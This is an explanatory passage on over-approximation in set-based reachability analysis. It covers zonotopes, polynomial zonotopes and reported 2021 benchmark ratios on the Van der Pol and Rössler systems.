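The shape of the set can cause over-approximation that neither shorter steps nor more generators will reduce. Any convex set around the parabola $(x, x^2)$, for $x$ between −1 and 1, extends at least 1 above the curve at $x = 0$. Enclosing each half of the curve separately cuts the maximum excess height to a quarter of that, and a polynomial zonotope removes the excess without a split. Ordinary zonotopes also over-approximate some convex sets, because they must be symmetric about their center. A zonotope around a triangle has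 at least twice the triangle's area, however many generators it has.

In the 2021 tests, considerable over-approximation remained on some systems after automatic tuning. For each system, Wetzlinger and colleagues divided the width of 1,000 simulated end states by the width of the computed set and reported the smallest ratio over all variables. With linearisation and zonotopes, the ratio was between 0.51 and 0.88 on seven of the nine systems, but only 0.19 on the Van der Pol oscillator and 0.17 on the Rössler system. Keeping the quadratic terms and storing the sets as polynomial zonotopes raised these two ratios to 0.57 and 0.56 but took about four times as much computing time.
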